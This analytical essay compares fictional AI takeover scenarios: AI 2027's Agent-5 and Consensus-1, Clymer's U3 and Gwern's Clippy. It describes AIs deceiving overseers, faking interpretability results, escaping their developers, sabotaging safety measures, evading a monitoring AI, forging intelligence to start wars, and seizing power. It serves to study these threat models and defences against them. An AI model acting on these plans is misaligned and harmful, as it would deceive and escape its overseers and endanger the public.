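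OpenBrain also releases Agent-5 to the public. It first produces a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe to use, which shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. The AI Futures Project notes that this safety case is correct, but it only rules out misuse by someone like a terrorist, not the danger from Agent-5 itself. People nevertheless become more confident in Agent-5. Many lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the transition so well that they don't mind, and the politicians it advises are unusually generous to them. People now treat the safety researchers as a joke because their predictions of disaster keep failing to come true.

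Agent-5's greatest remaining weakness is that it depends on people for physical work. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that physical infrastructure is the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists inside datacentres. Agent-5 needs factories and robots, and it persuades governments to provide them by frightening the military.

Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can produce weapons that can resist them. It has also shown in every wargame that it is by far the best strategist the United States has. The commanders are uncomfortable about removing humans from military decisions, but they think they will lose to China otherwise, so they agree and speed up Agent-5's deployment. The Chinese AIs are making the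 same argument in Beijing.

Even if these warnings are exaggerated at first, they become accurate as each side responds to the other. An American official who checked would find that China really was building terrifying weapons, but would have more trouble discovering that it was doing so on similar advice. The AI Futures Project imagines Agent-5 analysing military intelligence, among other jobs. That work now occupies close to a million people, so the official might well end up asking Agent-5 to check its own warning.

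The scare also depends on cooperation between the two countries' AIs. China's DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. *AI 2027 Response* finds this implausible, because Agent-5 is so much more powerful and the two would have difficulty negotiating. It seems DeepCent-2 could instead warn the Chinese government in return for protection. But the warning would also give China's leaders reason to suspect DeepCent-2, and Americans would have little reason to believe a Chinese AI that told them to switch off their own.

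Rival AIs could leave humans powerless even without a secret alliance. Kokotajlo pointed out to Patel that Cortés had to interrupt his conquest of Mexico to fight a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him. European powers fought one another throughout the colonial period and still took over much of the world. Without an alliance, however, the treaty in the next part of AI 2027 would need a different explanation.

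Both countries create special economic zones to build weapons faster. In these zones, AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for very high salaries, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

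The AI Futures Project compares this to the conversion of civilian factories during the Second World War, but about five times as fast. The human economy takes roughly 20 years to double. The team estimates that a self-sufficient robot economy could double in about one year, since a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. In 2028 the zones can also trade with the human economy and use its old equipment, so they grow even faster.

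But a car factory can buy its steel, machine tools and electricity from other companies, so its output doesn't show how quickly a whole economy could copy itself. Patel questioned whether even a superintelligence could skip the years of trial and error that went into earlier industrial revolutions. Kokotajlo summed up the disagreement as being between about one year and ten, and argued that a superintelligence would need less practice to learn the same amount.

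The difference matters because Agent-5 cannot use force safely until it has enough robots. If that took ten years, it would have to deceive several successive governments, and people would keep their physical advantage for most of that time. Alexander told Patel that without an arms race, the AIs would be more likely to sit in their datacentres until somebody agreed to let them out. Officials could refuse to create the zones, or build them more slowly under ordinary regulations, but they don't because they expect the other country to go ahead.

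### 2029 and 2030: the treaty and the end of human control

By 2029, both countries have enormous arsenals, including swarms of insect-sized drones and missiles that are much harder to intercept. After a long debate, with AIs advising both sides, they agree to stop the buildup. The central part of the deal, proposed by the AIs, is that each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a joint successor designed to want both America and China to flourish, along with everyone else. Under international monitoring, the United States ceremoniously replaces the chips running Agent-5, and China does the same with its own AI.

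The idea behind the treaty is reasonable. If people knew how to give a superintelligence the right goals, they could build one that was bound to obey a treaty, and neither government would have to trust the other. If the United States broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight China while 30% of its own infrastructure, now running on AIs loyal to the treaty, turned against it. A country could hide a datacentre, but once the new AI ran most of its other machines, the AI would help find it.

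But both sides would have to trust Consensus-1 without being able to check its goals. Inspectors can verify that technicians have replaced the chips, but they still depend on AIs to explain how the AI running on the new ones works. Consensus-1 is a compromise between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and it has the distorted goals of both. The leaders think they are ending a dangerous arms race, but they are also giving up the last rival superintelligence that might have had a reason to expose the deception.

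For a while, life is extremely good. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and the Dow Jones has passed one million. Leaders and managers still do their jobs, but only as a formality, while most other people live on a generous basic income. Everybody knows the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to. People grow more confident with each week that this doesn't happen that it never will, but Consensus-1 is only waiting because more power would make its victory more certain.

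By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and it needs the land where people live. Consensus-1 no longer needs governments' consent to take this land, but it still asks, and they still have the legal right to refuse. The robot economy's pollution would once have caused resistance, but officials readily agree because the zones are worth trillions of dollars and the AIs have achieved what the AI Futures Project calls "total capture of government and media". In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle and wipes them out.

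### Could a typical lobbyist have done it?

Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and corporate politics. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that an AI could persuade a typical person to betray his country just by typing to him, so this doesn't happen in the story. The team argues that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma of a typical corporate lobbyist.

Most of the officials already want to do what Agent-5 suggests. The committee wants to beat China, the generals want better weapons, and politicians want a growing economy. AI 2027's summary of the ending describes the AI's wide deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways". Officials also have the opposition party, voters and unemployment to worry about, so they spend little time questioning whether Agent-5 is loyal.

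*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture the AI as a salesman. In its example, an AI wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI was right about an earlier infrastructure bill, and when she ignored its concerns, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her the adviser is undermining her. A think tank report written with AI help seems to confirm this, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, and angry constituent emails arrive, some of them fake. When she asks for opposing evidence, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find.

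No single conversation in the example has to be irresistible, because the politician has good reason to trust the AI in general and no particular reason to doubt this claim. The author doesn't think an AI could convince people of something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3, and neither the example nor AI 2027 requires this. But the example also depends on the AI influencing the think tank, the chief of staff and the emails, which most lobbyists couldn't do.

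The same is true of AI 2027. The team's claim is about political skill, but in explaining it they also mention Agent-5's speed, the quality of its advice and its ability to predict events. These matter much more for some steps than for others.

| Step | What a typical lobbyist could do | What else Agent-5 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the committee's trust | Tell members what they already want to believe | The ability to fake technical evidence that passes every test |
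| Become the officials' main adviser | Be friendly, well informed and easy to reach | Better advice than any human can give, available to all of them at once |
| Trade favours | Find out what two senators want and suggest a deal | Private knowledge of most of the government |
| Break the law without getting caught | Judge which officials are vulnerable | Extremely reliable predictions of who might find out |
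| Start the arms buildup | Use the military's existing fear of China | New weapons within months, and a secret agreement with China's AI |
| Replace Agent-5 with Consensus-1 | Promote a popular peace treaty | A joint successor that serves both AIs and that humans cannot check |

Agent-5's access probably makes the biggest difference. A human lobbyist represents known clients, and officials can hear from lobbyists on the other side. Agent-5 advises people on both sides of a deal, and they don't know that it has interests of its own. Each side may also have told it things in confidence. No lobbyist has ever been in this position, but even one with average charm could be extremely powerful in it.

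Speed also matters, because Agent-5 wins over most of the government within a few months. Human lobbyists might achieve some of the same things over ten years, but that would leave time for elections, investigations and better methods of testing AIs. The story depends even more on Agent-5's superhuman technical work. If Agent-5 could not fake the interpretability results, the committee might discover the truth about Agent-5 before it spoke to any senators.

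It also has to avoid serious mistakes for more than two years. Patel objected that liars usually get caught because a false story is hard to keep consistent, and that a copy cut off from the others would eventually contradict them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI does get caught in AI 2027, when researchers find the evidence against Agent-4, and that people frightened of Chinese weapons would probably dismiss a later slip too.

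Alexander added that people get used to alarming behaviour once they can explain it. They might once have seen an AI lying or threatening someone as proof of misalignment, but when it happened, they dismissed it as a side effect of training. He expects developers to train away each new problem until the AI makes the last mistake that anyone worries about. This explains how people could miss a series of small warnings, but it is less convincing for a single, unambiguous one, such as a copy of Agent-5 revealing the whole plan. Agent-5 needs superhuman reliability to prevent that.

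The team has sometimes relied on a stronger version of its claim. AI 2027's summary says the AI uses "superhuman planning and persuasion capabilities" to make its deployment go smoothly, and Kokotajlo has cited the AI's superhuman political skill to explain why officials would not resist. Agent-5 could probably win over the committee and the President with ordinary political skill, because they already agree with it. But an ordinary lobbyist with Agent-5's motives could not gain control of the whole government.

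### Whether officials could have protected themselves

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his response to AI 2027 that a politician dealing with a superhumanly persuasive AI could have another AI, slightly less capable but loyal to her, check what the first one told her. It might be enough for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions to have such help in time, even if the whole population didn't. Buterin knows many people in such roles who already consult several AIs.

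Kokotajlo asked who would supply the second AI. None of OpenBrain's rivals has an AI that is both trustworthy and almost as capable. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would have no reason to trust a Chinese one. Although AI 2027 doesn't say so, he imagines the leading companies buy, join with or defeat their competitors during 2028. A small company might learn how to build a trustworthy AI that year, but it would be too late, and Agent-5 could use regulation to hold the company back.

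This answer is persuasive if one company is far ahead. Even in a closer race, an official would need at least one of the competing AIs to be honest. Kokotajlo doubts that any would be, because a company that took the time to make its AI safe would probably fall more than three months behind.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that officials could also avoid giving one company's AI control of the whole military by having different units use AIs from different companies, though he worried that the AIs might all be misaligned and work together. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would be safe even if OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He thought it would not, because this would slow the country down in its race with China, officials had already decided in late 2027 that the AIs were safe, and the AIs would be skilled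 enough at politics to steer officials away from it.

The first two reasons would apply even if Agent-5 had no special political ability, but they depend on human judgements that could change. AI 2027's race ending never mentions the presidential election due in November 2028, which could bring in officials who had no part in the earlier decisions and have a political motive to question them. Agent-5 might win over these officials too, but the story would have to explain how.

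Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, asked why misaligned AIs would make deals only with each other. If one of them helped the humans, it could expose the rest. Governments might be better partners than other AIs, because they can make promises through legal institutions, while AIs secretly breaking the law have less reason to believe one another. Finnveden thought humans were unlikely to offer an AI a large share of future resources and might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth.

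Davidson also proposed a way for OpenBrain's employees to catch an AI that was holding back protective technology. They could ask it for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts make a separate list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, they would have a reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what an omission meant. He argued that if outside experts made a similar list of ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, the company would probably not be doing any of the top ten, but most people would not conclude that it was evil.

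Finnveden replied that a company's staff have much more power over their own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this and said it would be "a different situation" if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted Agent-5 and worried about China, and only a few junior employees were still suspicious.

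## Joshua Clymer's two-year takeover story

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a takeover that starts in early 2025 and takes about two years. Its AI, U3, has much less use for governments than Agent-5, which wins officials over and leaves their governments intact. U3 tricks governments into a war with each other, then overcomes what is left of them.

The plot summary in this section comes from an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography. The abstract gives the order of events but explains few of them, so the mechanisms discussed afterwards are possible explanations and may differ from Clymer's.

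### The plot

At the start of the story, AI models can already operate a computer and are improving quickly. A developer trains a far more powerful successor, U3, in self-improvement loops, and U3 soon automates the company's research. Some people worry that U3 may be misaligned and that nobody can follow its internal reasoning, but competition with other companies and countries is so intense that these worries make little difference.

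U3 develops goals of its own and hides them by being cooperative. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure, sabotages the safety measures and spreads around the world, including to rival countries and to rogue networks independent of its developer. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, so that they cannot resist it. A biological attack follows, and societies collapse. U3 outpaces the remnants of human governments, using hidden industrial bases it has prepared and human collaborators it has recruited. It confines the few survivors to places it manages.

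Clymer's story is close to AI 2027 until U3 becomes superintelligent. In both, an AI takes over its developer's research, people notice warning signs, and the race gives the company a reason to continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats losing control of AI as a less familiar danger of an arms race, and one that policymakers need to recognise. It also quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that will count every safety delay as a loss. The slogan is weaker evidence of how Trump would react to a specific warning, since politicians can talk about winning in public and still stop a project that frightens them.

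### Starting a war with false information

Unlike Agent-5, U3 doesn't need officials to trust its judgement, only to believe certain claims. A general who refused to use any AI could still order an attack if forged intercepts and satellite images convinced him that an enemy was about to strike. He would be making his own decision, perhaps a sensible one, based on evidence that U3 had invented.

This differs from co-option, in which a government follows the AI on one question after another. U3 steers a single decision, which can be enough if it starts a war, and doesn't need to influence the government's policy on taxes or factories.

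One forged report would probably not be enough. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and a report arrives that is five times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Three such reports from independent sources would multiply the odds by 5³ = 125, giving

125 ÷ (125 + 99) ≈ 0.56,

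or 56%. If all three came from the same forger, officials should count them as one report and stay near 5%. The numbers are invented, but they show what U3 has to do. It must make one source look like several, and the forgeries must agree with each other and with whatever real evidence the officials have.

Intelligence agencies therefore care a great deal about where information comes from. Fortune (2024) reported in May that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said analysts had to be able to identify the origin of information with "absolute certainty". He would not say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

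Mulchandani's rule would make U3's task harder if analysts could check the original source without using a system U3 controlled. If U3 had compromised both the database and the program that summarised it, a citation would lead the analyst to another forgery. Agencies would need sources U3 could not reach, such as an officer who had seen the supposed missile site in person, but in a crisis they might not have time to send one.

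Officials have both believed and rejected false information in the past. In 2003, American officials argued for invading Iraq partly by citing a defector code-named Curveball, whose claims about mobile weapons laboratories he later admitted he had made up. Some intelligence officers had doubted him, but his claims supported what senior officials already believed. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

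The Iraqi case is the better precedent for U3's method, because somebody invented the evidence and officials were inclined to accept it. But the United States was far stronger than Iraq and did not expect a devastating counterattack. Leaders considering war with another major power would have much more reason to keep checking the evidence. U3 would be most likely to succeed if two governments already expected war and each thought it dangerous to let the other strike first.

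U3 also has to keep the war from destroying what it needs. The war in the story is conventional, but a war between major powers would probably involve countries with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike could destroy the datacentres U3 runs on. U3 would need to frighten leaders enough to make them fight but not enough to make them launch nuclear weapons. A false report might start the fighting without giving U3 any control over how it ended, and the same fabricated evidence could affect people differently.

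### How long the deception has to last

U3's task is easier than Agent-5's in one respect. Discovery would be dangerous for Agent-5 at any time before it had its robots, while U3's forgeries might need to survive only until the armies were fighting. U3 could leave evidence that investigators would find in a month, because by then each government would have real casualties to avenge and a real enemy to defend itself against.

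Discovery before the war would be much worse for U3, because two hostile governments would learn that they had a common enemy and might cooperate to shut U3 down. They would still need to trust each other's evidence, which would be difficult if both suspected a forgery. A call between leaders would not reassure them, since a government about to attack would also deny it. They would probably have to exchange something harder to fake, such as access for inspectors or a visible withdrawal of troops.

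*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which humans try a similar trick and get caught. A robotics company launches an unauthorised attack on a hostile country's drone facilities, and its own government sends in law enforcement. Fearing for their lives and freedom, the executives secretly cyberattack their government to distract it and make it more willing to attack the foreign country. The government traces the cyberattack and uses military force against the company. The precedent terrifies robotics companies elsewhere, and many end up fighting their own governments.

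The executives had an obvious motive, and the government was already investigating them. U3 might be harder to trace. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which discusses using public information to detect an AI escaping human control, points out that investigators usually map an attacker's relationships, affiliations and communications. An AI agent has no such human network, although the company that developed it can provide some early clues. Investigators may also be unable to infer its intentions, which depend on its training. It could also acquire resources in hours, while human campaigns take weeks or months.

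U3 gives up part of this advantage when it recruits people and builds industrial bases. Its collaborators have bank accounts, friends and travel records, and a factory needs land, electricity and deliveries. U3 could deceive many collaborators about whom they were working for, but the operation would still leave evidence that police and intelligence agencies know how to find. Preparing for the collapse may therefore be riskier for U3 than forging the evidence that starts the war.

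### The cost of breaking the state

U3 needs those bases because it destroys the economy it would otherwise depend on, whereas Agent-5 can keep using the world's existing factories and power stations. After the war and the biological attack, U3 can't count on anyone to repair a transformer or make a replacement chip, so it has to prepare for this beforehand without officials noticing.

In return, U3 has much weaker opponents. It only has to match the industrial power of whatever survives, not that of an intact United States or China. Whether it can do this in two years depends on how large its hidden industry is at the start and how fast that industry grows.

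For example, suppose U3's bases start with 1% of the surviving governments' industrial capacity, and the governments stop growing. U3 must double its capacity about 6.6 times to catch up, since 2^6.6 ≈ 100. If it can double every three months, this takes about 20 months. If each doubling takes a year, the rate AI 2027's team thought possible for a self-sufficient robot economy, it takes more than six and a half years. U3 could catch up sooner if it had secretly built much more capacity, or if the collapse were so complete that the governments' capacity kept shrinking.

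According to the abstract, the whole story takes about two years, including the time U3 needs to become superintelligent, spread and start the war. Even at the three-month rate, the last stage alone would take most of that time. The timetable therefore seems to require either a large hidden base or the almost total collapse of governments. A base that large would be harder to keep secret, and a collapse that severe would leave U3 with fewer people and working machines to use outside its own bases.

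It is also unclear why U3 would take these risks instead of waiting, as Agent-5 does. U3 might expect its developer to replace it with an AI that had different goals, or safety researchers to discover what it was doing. But if U3 controlled its company as completely as the abstract suggests, it could probably delay both and would have less reason to hurry.

### What officials would have to get wrong

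AI 2027's race ending requires most senior officials to rely on the same AI for years. In Clymer's story, a few leaders only have to believe false evidence for long enough to start a war, and they don't have to like AI or even know that U3 exists.

Agent-5 mostly suggests what officials already want, but U3 needs them to start or join a war between major powers, which most leaders would try hard to avoid.

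The two routes also call for different defences. Independent human advisers could help an official notice that Agent-5 was giving her one-sided advice, but they would do little against U3 if they had read the same forged reports. Against U3, governments would need independent ways of collecting information, some of them kept off networks that an AI could compromise. These would also offer some protection from Agent-5, which tells American commanders that China is building new weapons. U3 can then try to make a government act before it has finished checking. Weapons and communications that could survive a first strike would help leaders wait for better evidence without fearing that the delay would leave them defenceless.

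Clymer is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and previously worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, a July 2025 episode of The Trajectory, the podcaster Daniel Faggella describes him as concerned with how ready institutions are for AGI, and especially with near-term failures in governance. They discussed intelligence agencies, the military and AI companies as institutions that might fail under pressure from AGI, and the secrecy surrounding them.

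Secrecy could help U3. Employees who suspected it was misaligned might be unable to warn anyone outside the company, and only a few people with clearance could examine the evidence for war. Governments still need secrecy to keep foreign spies, and U3 itself, from learning which sources they trust, but they could reduce the risk by giving a second, independent team full access to the evidence.

### The early 2025 start

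The two years in Clymer's story end in early 2027. As of October 2026, about 20 months have passed and events are far behind the story's schedule. Major powers have not fought the war it describes, and U3 would have only a few months left to bring about that war, the collapse and its own victory.

The story begins with AI models that can operate a computer, which existed in early 2025, but the next stages have been slower to arrive. Counting the two years from when an AI first automates its developer's research would not entirely fix the timetable, because the whole scenario would then take longer than two years. Clymer presented the story as a way a takeover could happen, so the missed dates count against its speed much more than against its sequence of events.

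AI systems have been developing the abilities U3 needs to take over its company's computers. *Signals in the Noise* cites a 2025 review that found modest progress in programming, using computers autonomously, breaking into digital systems and evading human oversight. In June 2026, the paper judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities required for one of its loss-of-control scenarios. That judgement relies partly on the 2025 review, so it may understate what the newest systems can do. The paper also reports that experts disagree greatly about the next several years, with some calling loss of control implausible and others a serious possibility.

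*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters of detailed scenarios argue that they force critics to identify the step they doubt. The most doubtful step in Clymer's story is probably U3 preparing an industrial base that can survive the collapse. False intelligence has helped start a war before, but nobody has secretly built an economy that could outgrow what was left of the world's governments.

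## Gwern's Clippy story

The AI in Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, needs about a month to defeat the world's governments, compared with about two years for Clymer's AI, and has nearly won after the first week. Unlike Agent-5 in AI 2027, it never advises anyone. It considers working with human institutions but decides they are too slow.

Gwern wrote the story to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks. He used only types of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about in 2022. The headings mark elapsed time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and the last three have nothing under them.

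*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is full of jokes, internet memes and technical terms that look invented. Many of the terms link to real research papers and incidents, but the page hides the links until the reader reaches the end. In the comments on the version posted to the LessWrong forum, Gwern explained that he wanted readers to dismiss the technical language as made up, then go back and discover how much was real. *Clippy²*, a reader's summary, estimates that the story takes less than half an hour to read and that the annotations would take weeks.

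### How an overnight experiment becomes "Clippy"

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, needs to run one more experiment because a reviewer wants error bars in his paper. He works on automated machine learning, in which a program searches for better learning programs so that people don't have to design them. His program, HQU, builds learning programs from very basic operations, tests them in simulated games, and keeps and varies those that earn the most reward. It rediscovers neural networks and the usual ways of training them. It also learns to keep learning as it works, and carries what it has learned into the next task.

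The researcher starts the run and goes to a bar. HQU moves on to predicting text, browsing websites and programming, because AIs that can act are more useful to MoogleBook than AIs that only answer questions. HQU learns from this variety of tasks that the way to solve most problems is to take control of its surroundings.

At some point HQU makes a slightly better design choice than usual, and the improvements compound. Gwern suggests several possible causes, including one changed line of code, a hardware fault and luck, but doesn't choose between them. At 3 a.m., with nobody watching the logs, HQU acquires the concept of being an agent in a world, which appears as a small bump on the graphs. Researchers had expected this to require models at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence.

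HQU then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. (Clippy was also Microsoft's paperclip-shaped office assistant, which the story's title alludes to.) To predict the next word on the page, HQU has to model how Clippy thinks, and it notices that Clippy's situation matches its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy.

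### Clippy's Wager

HQU imagines Clippy seizing the computers that calculate its reward, setting the reward much higher, and taking over the world so that nobody can ever interrupt it. HQU estimates that this would earn far more than anything it has received so far. One reader proposed calling the decision that follows "Clippy's Wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life makes belief in God the best bet.

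Suppose an ordinary task earns 100 points, while acting like Clippy earns R points if HQU really is Clippy and nothing otherwise. Acting like Clippy is better on average if

0.00001 × R > 100,

which means that R must be more than 10 million. If HQU expects a billion points, acting like Clippy is worth 10,000 on average, or 100 times as much as the task, even though it earns nothing 99,999 times out of 100,000. Only the probability comes from the story.

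HQU's choices start to shift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers, and HQU takes this as further evidence that it is Clippy. Its estimate of the probability reaches 0.1%, and the log odds rise by one every hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 each hour, and the estimate would reach 50% after about seven more hours. Before then, HQU finds a badly built website, asks itself what Clippy would do, breaks in and copies itself out. Gwern calls it Clippy from then on.

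HQU is wrong to treat its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy. An action supports a hypothesis only if the action is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An AI that was not Clippy but had made the same calculation would also start learning to break into computers, so doing this shouldn't change HQU's estimate of the probability that it is Clippy. Correcting this mistake would not save anyone if R were large enough, because a probability of 0.001% would then be enough by itself.

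Pascal's critics objected that other gods might reward other beliefs, and the same objection also applies to this wager. One LessWrong commenter argued, as a joke, that an AI would more probably identify with CelestAI, an AI in My Little Pony fan fiction that satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies". Another asked why HQU should not behave like an aligned AI first, since it could still take over later if it turned out to be Clippy. A third replied that Clippy's plan attracts HQU because it would raise HQU's own reward, while stories about friendly AIs give it no such plan to copy. This defence is reasonable, but HQU should also consider that the website might be a test, and that MoogleBook might delete any AI that broke in.

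The reward must also be able to grow almost without limit. Suppose HQU can earn at most one point per step and values each step 1% less than the one before. Everything it could ever earn is then worth no more than

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points,

and one chance in 100,000 of getting that is worth a thousandth of a point. An AI with this kind of reward would carry on with its task.

HQU may not calculate expected reward at all. As a commenter pointed out, training reinforces whatever earned reward in the past, and HQU has never earned any by taking over a world. Gwern assumes that HQU has learned to pursue reward in general, but training could instead leave an AI with the habits that earned reward in the past, as it does with Agent-4 in AI 2027.

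### A takeover in about a week

Once outside MoogleBook, Clippy has to decide whether to hide. If nobody has noticed its escape, waiting for years would improve its chances. If somebody has, there is only one copy to find and destroy. Clippy cannot tell which is true, so it hurries, and Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make. (Nobody has noticed. The researcher is still asleep.)

An AI that expects people to search for it has little reason to court politicians, because gaining a senator's trust takes months. Agent-5 can spend that time on politics because its developer already trusts it. Clippy considers earning money legitimately, perhaps as an outsourcing company, but it thinks trying to work efficiently with humans would be like trying to improve horses by adding wheels.

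| Heading in the story | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Second to 1 Day | HQU trains, decides it may be Clippy and escapes | The researcher goes to a bar and then to bed |
| 1 Week, Friday to Sunday | Steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency, rents computers and takes over about a billion devices | Traders discover the theft on Saturday, after Clippy has cashed out |
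| Monday | Attacks researchers and public figures online, and destroys the government's most advanced AI | People quarrel on social media, and emergency services respond to an apparent terrorist attack |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | Takes over a secret supercomputer and trains a much larger successor | A few people realise that an enormous AI is loose |
| Thursday and the second Friday | The successor, Clippy2, starts work and matches or exceeds the best humans at almost everything | Parts of the internet shut down, which causes a global recession |
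| 1 Month | Controls the Earth and launches the remaining missiles, apparently to reach the stars | Nobody appears |

Clippy gains most of its power by copying itself and using more computers. If each of a billion devices runs one simulation at normal speed, Clippy gets a billion seconds, or almost 32 years, of practice every second.

In an aside during the story's final Friday, Gwern says that Clippy2 doesn't really think and only "fake-plans", then adds that the deaths are real. He confirmed in the comments that this passage was satire. He thinks a lack of consciousness doesn't affect how dangerous an AI is unless it permanently prevents the AI from doing something important.

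### What the story shows of governments

Clippy overwhelms governments rather than co-opting them. It first distracts them and frightens some of their leaders. Officials never ask for its advice or approve its plans, and hardly any of them know it exists.

The story's main regulation is the Taipei Entente, which followed an earlier accident with an AI called FluttershAI. It requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the threshold is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's real AI Act, passed in 2024, similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

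The limit's apparent safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Investigators think FluttershAI used more than 75,000 petaflop-days, but if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an equally capable model would need only about 9,400 after three years, and nobody would have to report it. The rule also gives researchers a reason to keep their runs small. HQU stays below the limit, so the researcher doesn't have to tell anyone about it. Gwern never says which countries belong to the Entente or how they enforce the rule.

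The government's best defence is LevAIthan, a huge AI at the national laboratories that detects strange patterns in markets and social media. Its designers divided it into many weaker models that communicate in readable language, and they sometimes replace one with a human so that the models cannot pass hidden messages. These measures make it safer but much slower. If people had to do even 5% of its work at human speed, it could never be more than 20 times as fast as people working alone.

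LevAIthan eventually tells its overseers to "push the big red button now". The middle managers who read the message don't have the authority to do so. They start a second run to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the machine with hijacked drones while they wait. The attack looks like environmental terrorism, and the firefighters and soldiers who respond prevent any repairs. The laboratory might have stopped Clippy if it had decided in advance which warnings justified an immediate shutdown and who could order one.

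Presidents appear in one passage, where Clippy builds imitations of them from everything they have said online. It uses these to confuse their associates and to practise messages meant to extract passwords or talk the presidents into "political paranoia and terror". This is the closest the story comes to an AI steering a head of government, but Gwern never shows a president making a decision because of it.

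Clippy has more effect on public opinion. It fakes inflammatory posts by researchers so that their employers will fire them, blackmails people, and writes a personal ideology for everyone who spends too much time online. Even the MoogleBook researcher wastes a day arguing about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal. Clippy doesn't need to convince everybody. One copy that writes a reply every second can keep 3,600 people arguing by answering each of them once an hour.

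When the better-coordinated parts of the internet finally shut down, some governments call the shutdown a Western provocation and an act of war, and attack the quarantine. The shutdown stops law-abiding companies but not most of the networks Clippy uses. The story then lists ways people mishandle nuclear weapons, and Gwern later told commenters that the AI triggers a nuclear war. This resembles U3's plan in Clymer's story, but Gwern doesn't describe how the war starts.

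### Technical objections and Gwern's replies

LessWrong's curators promoted the story, and one commenter called it the most cutting-edge depiction yet of how an AI could take over. Another reader, who knew many of the papers Gwern cites, couldn't work out how HQU was built. They asked why anyone would still use a slow evolutionary search in 20XX, and whether anything after the first day needed HQU's unusual design. If a very large language model would have done just as well, many of the references explain nothing in the plot, which is a serious problem because the story relies on them to make a sudden takeover believable.

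The commenter LGS argued that some links didn't support the text either. For example, Gwern cites MuZero, a game-playing program, for the idea that a network can learn to search through possible moves internally, but MuZero's search is built in. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that MuZero's network learns to predict the results of that search and might have learned to do some of it internally. LGS answered that the MuZero paper doesn't show that it had.

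A cryptography researcher found the flaw that lets Clippy steal its first money implausible. The researcher argued that nobody would use the type of arithmetic it involves, because the currency's security proofs would take minutes or hours instead of about a second. Gwern answered that cryptocurrency developers often do things experts consider absurd, and that inefficient code can help hide a deliberate flaw. In the story, the developers turn out to have planted this one.

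The same researcher thought that a copy of HQU spread across rented computers would run at least 100,000 times slower than the original. At that rate, a day's work would take about 270 years. The story partly accounts for this. At first, Clippy runs very slowly and uses its scattered computers for searching, which needs less communication between them than training a new model. But the story's events happen too quickly for a slowdown anywhere near that large.

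Other commenters doubted that Clippy could build anything. One pointed out that manufacturing depends on human labour in factories, and that a sudden attack might cause people to shut everything down. Gwern replied that his critics had forgotten the nuclear war and the engineered plagues, that Russia had failed to cut off Ukraine's internet, and that some computers need much less electricity than all of human civilisation. The commenter PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but thought it would then spend years rebuilding mines, power stations and factories, with a real risk of breaking down first. Gwern's replies are more convincing about how Clippy could defeat people than about how it would keep its machines running for the first few months afterwards.

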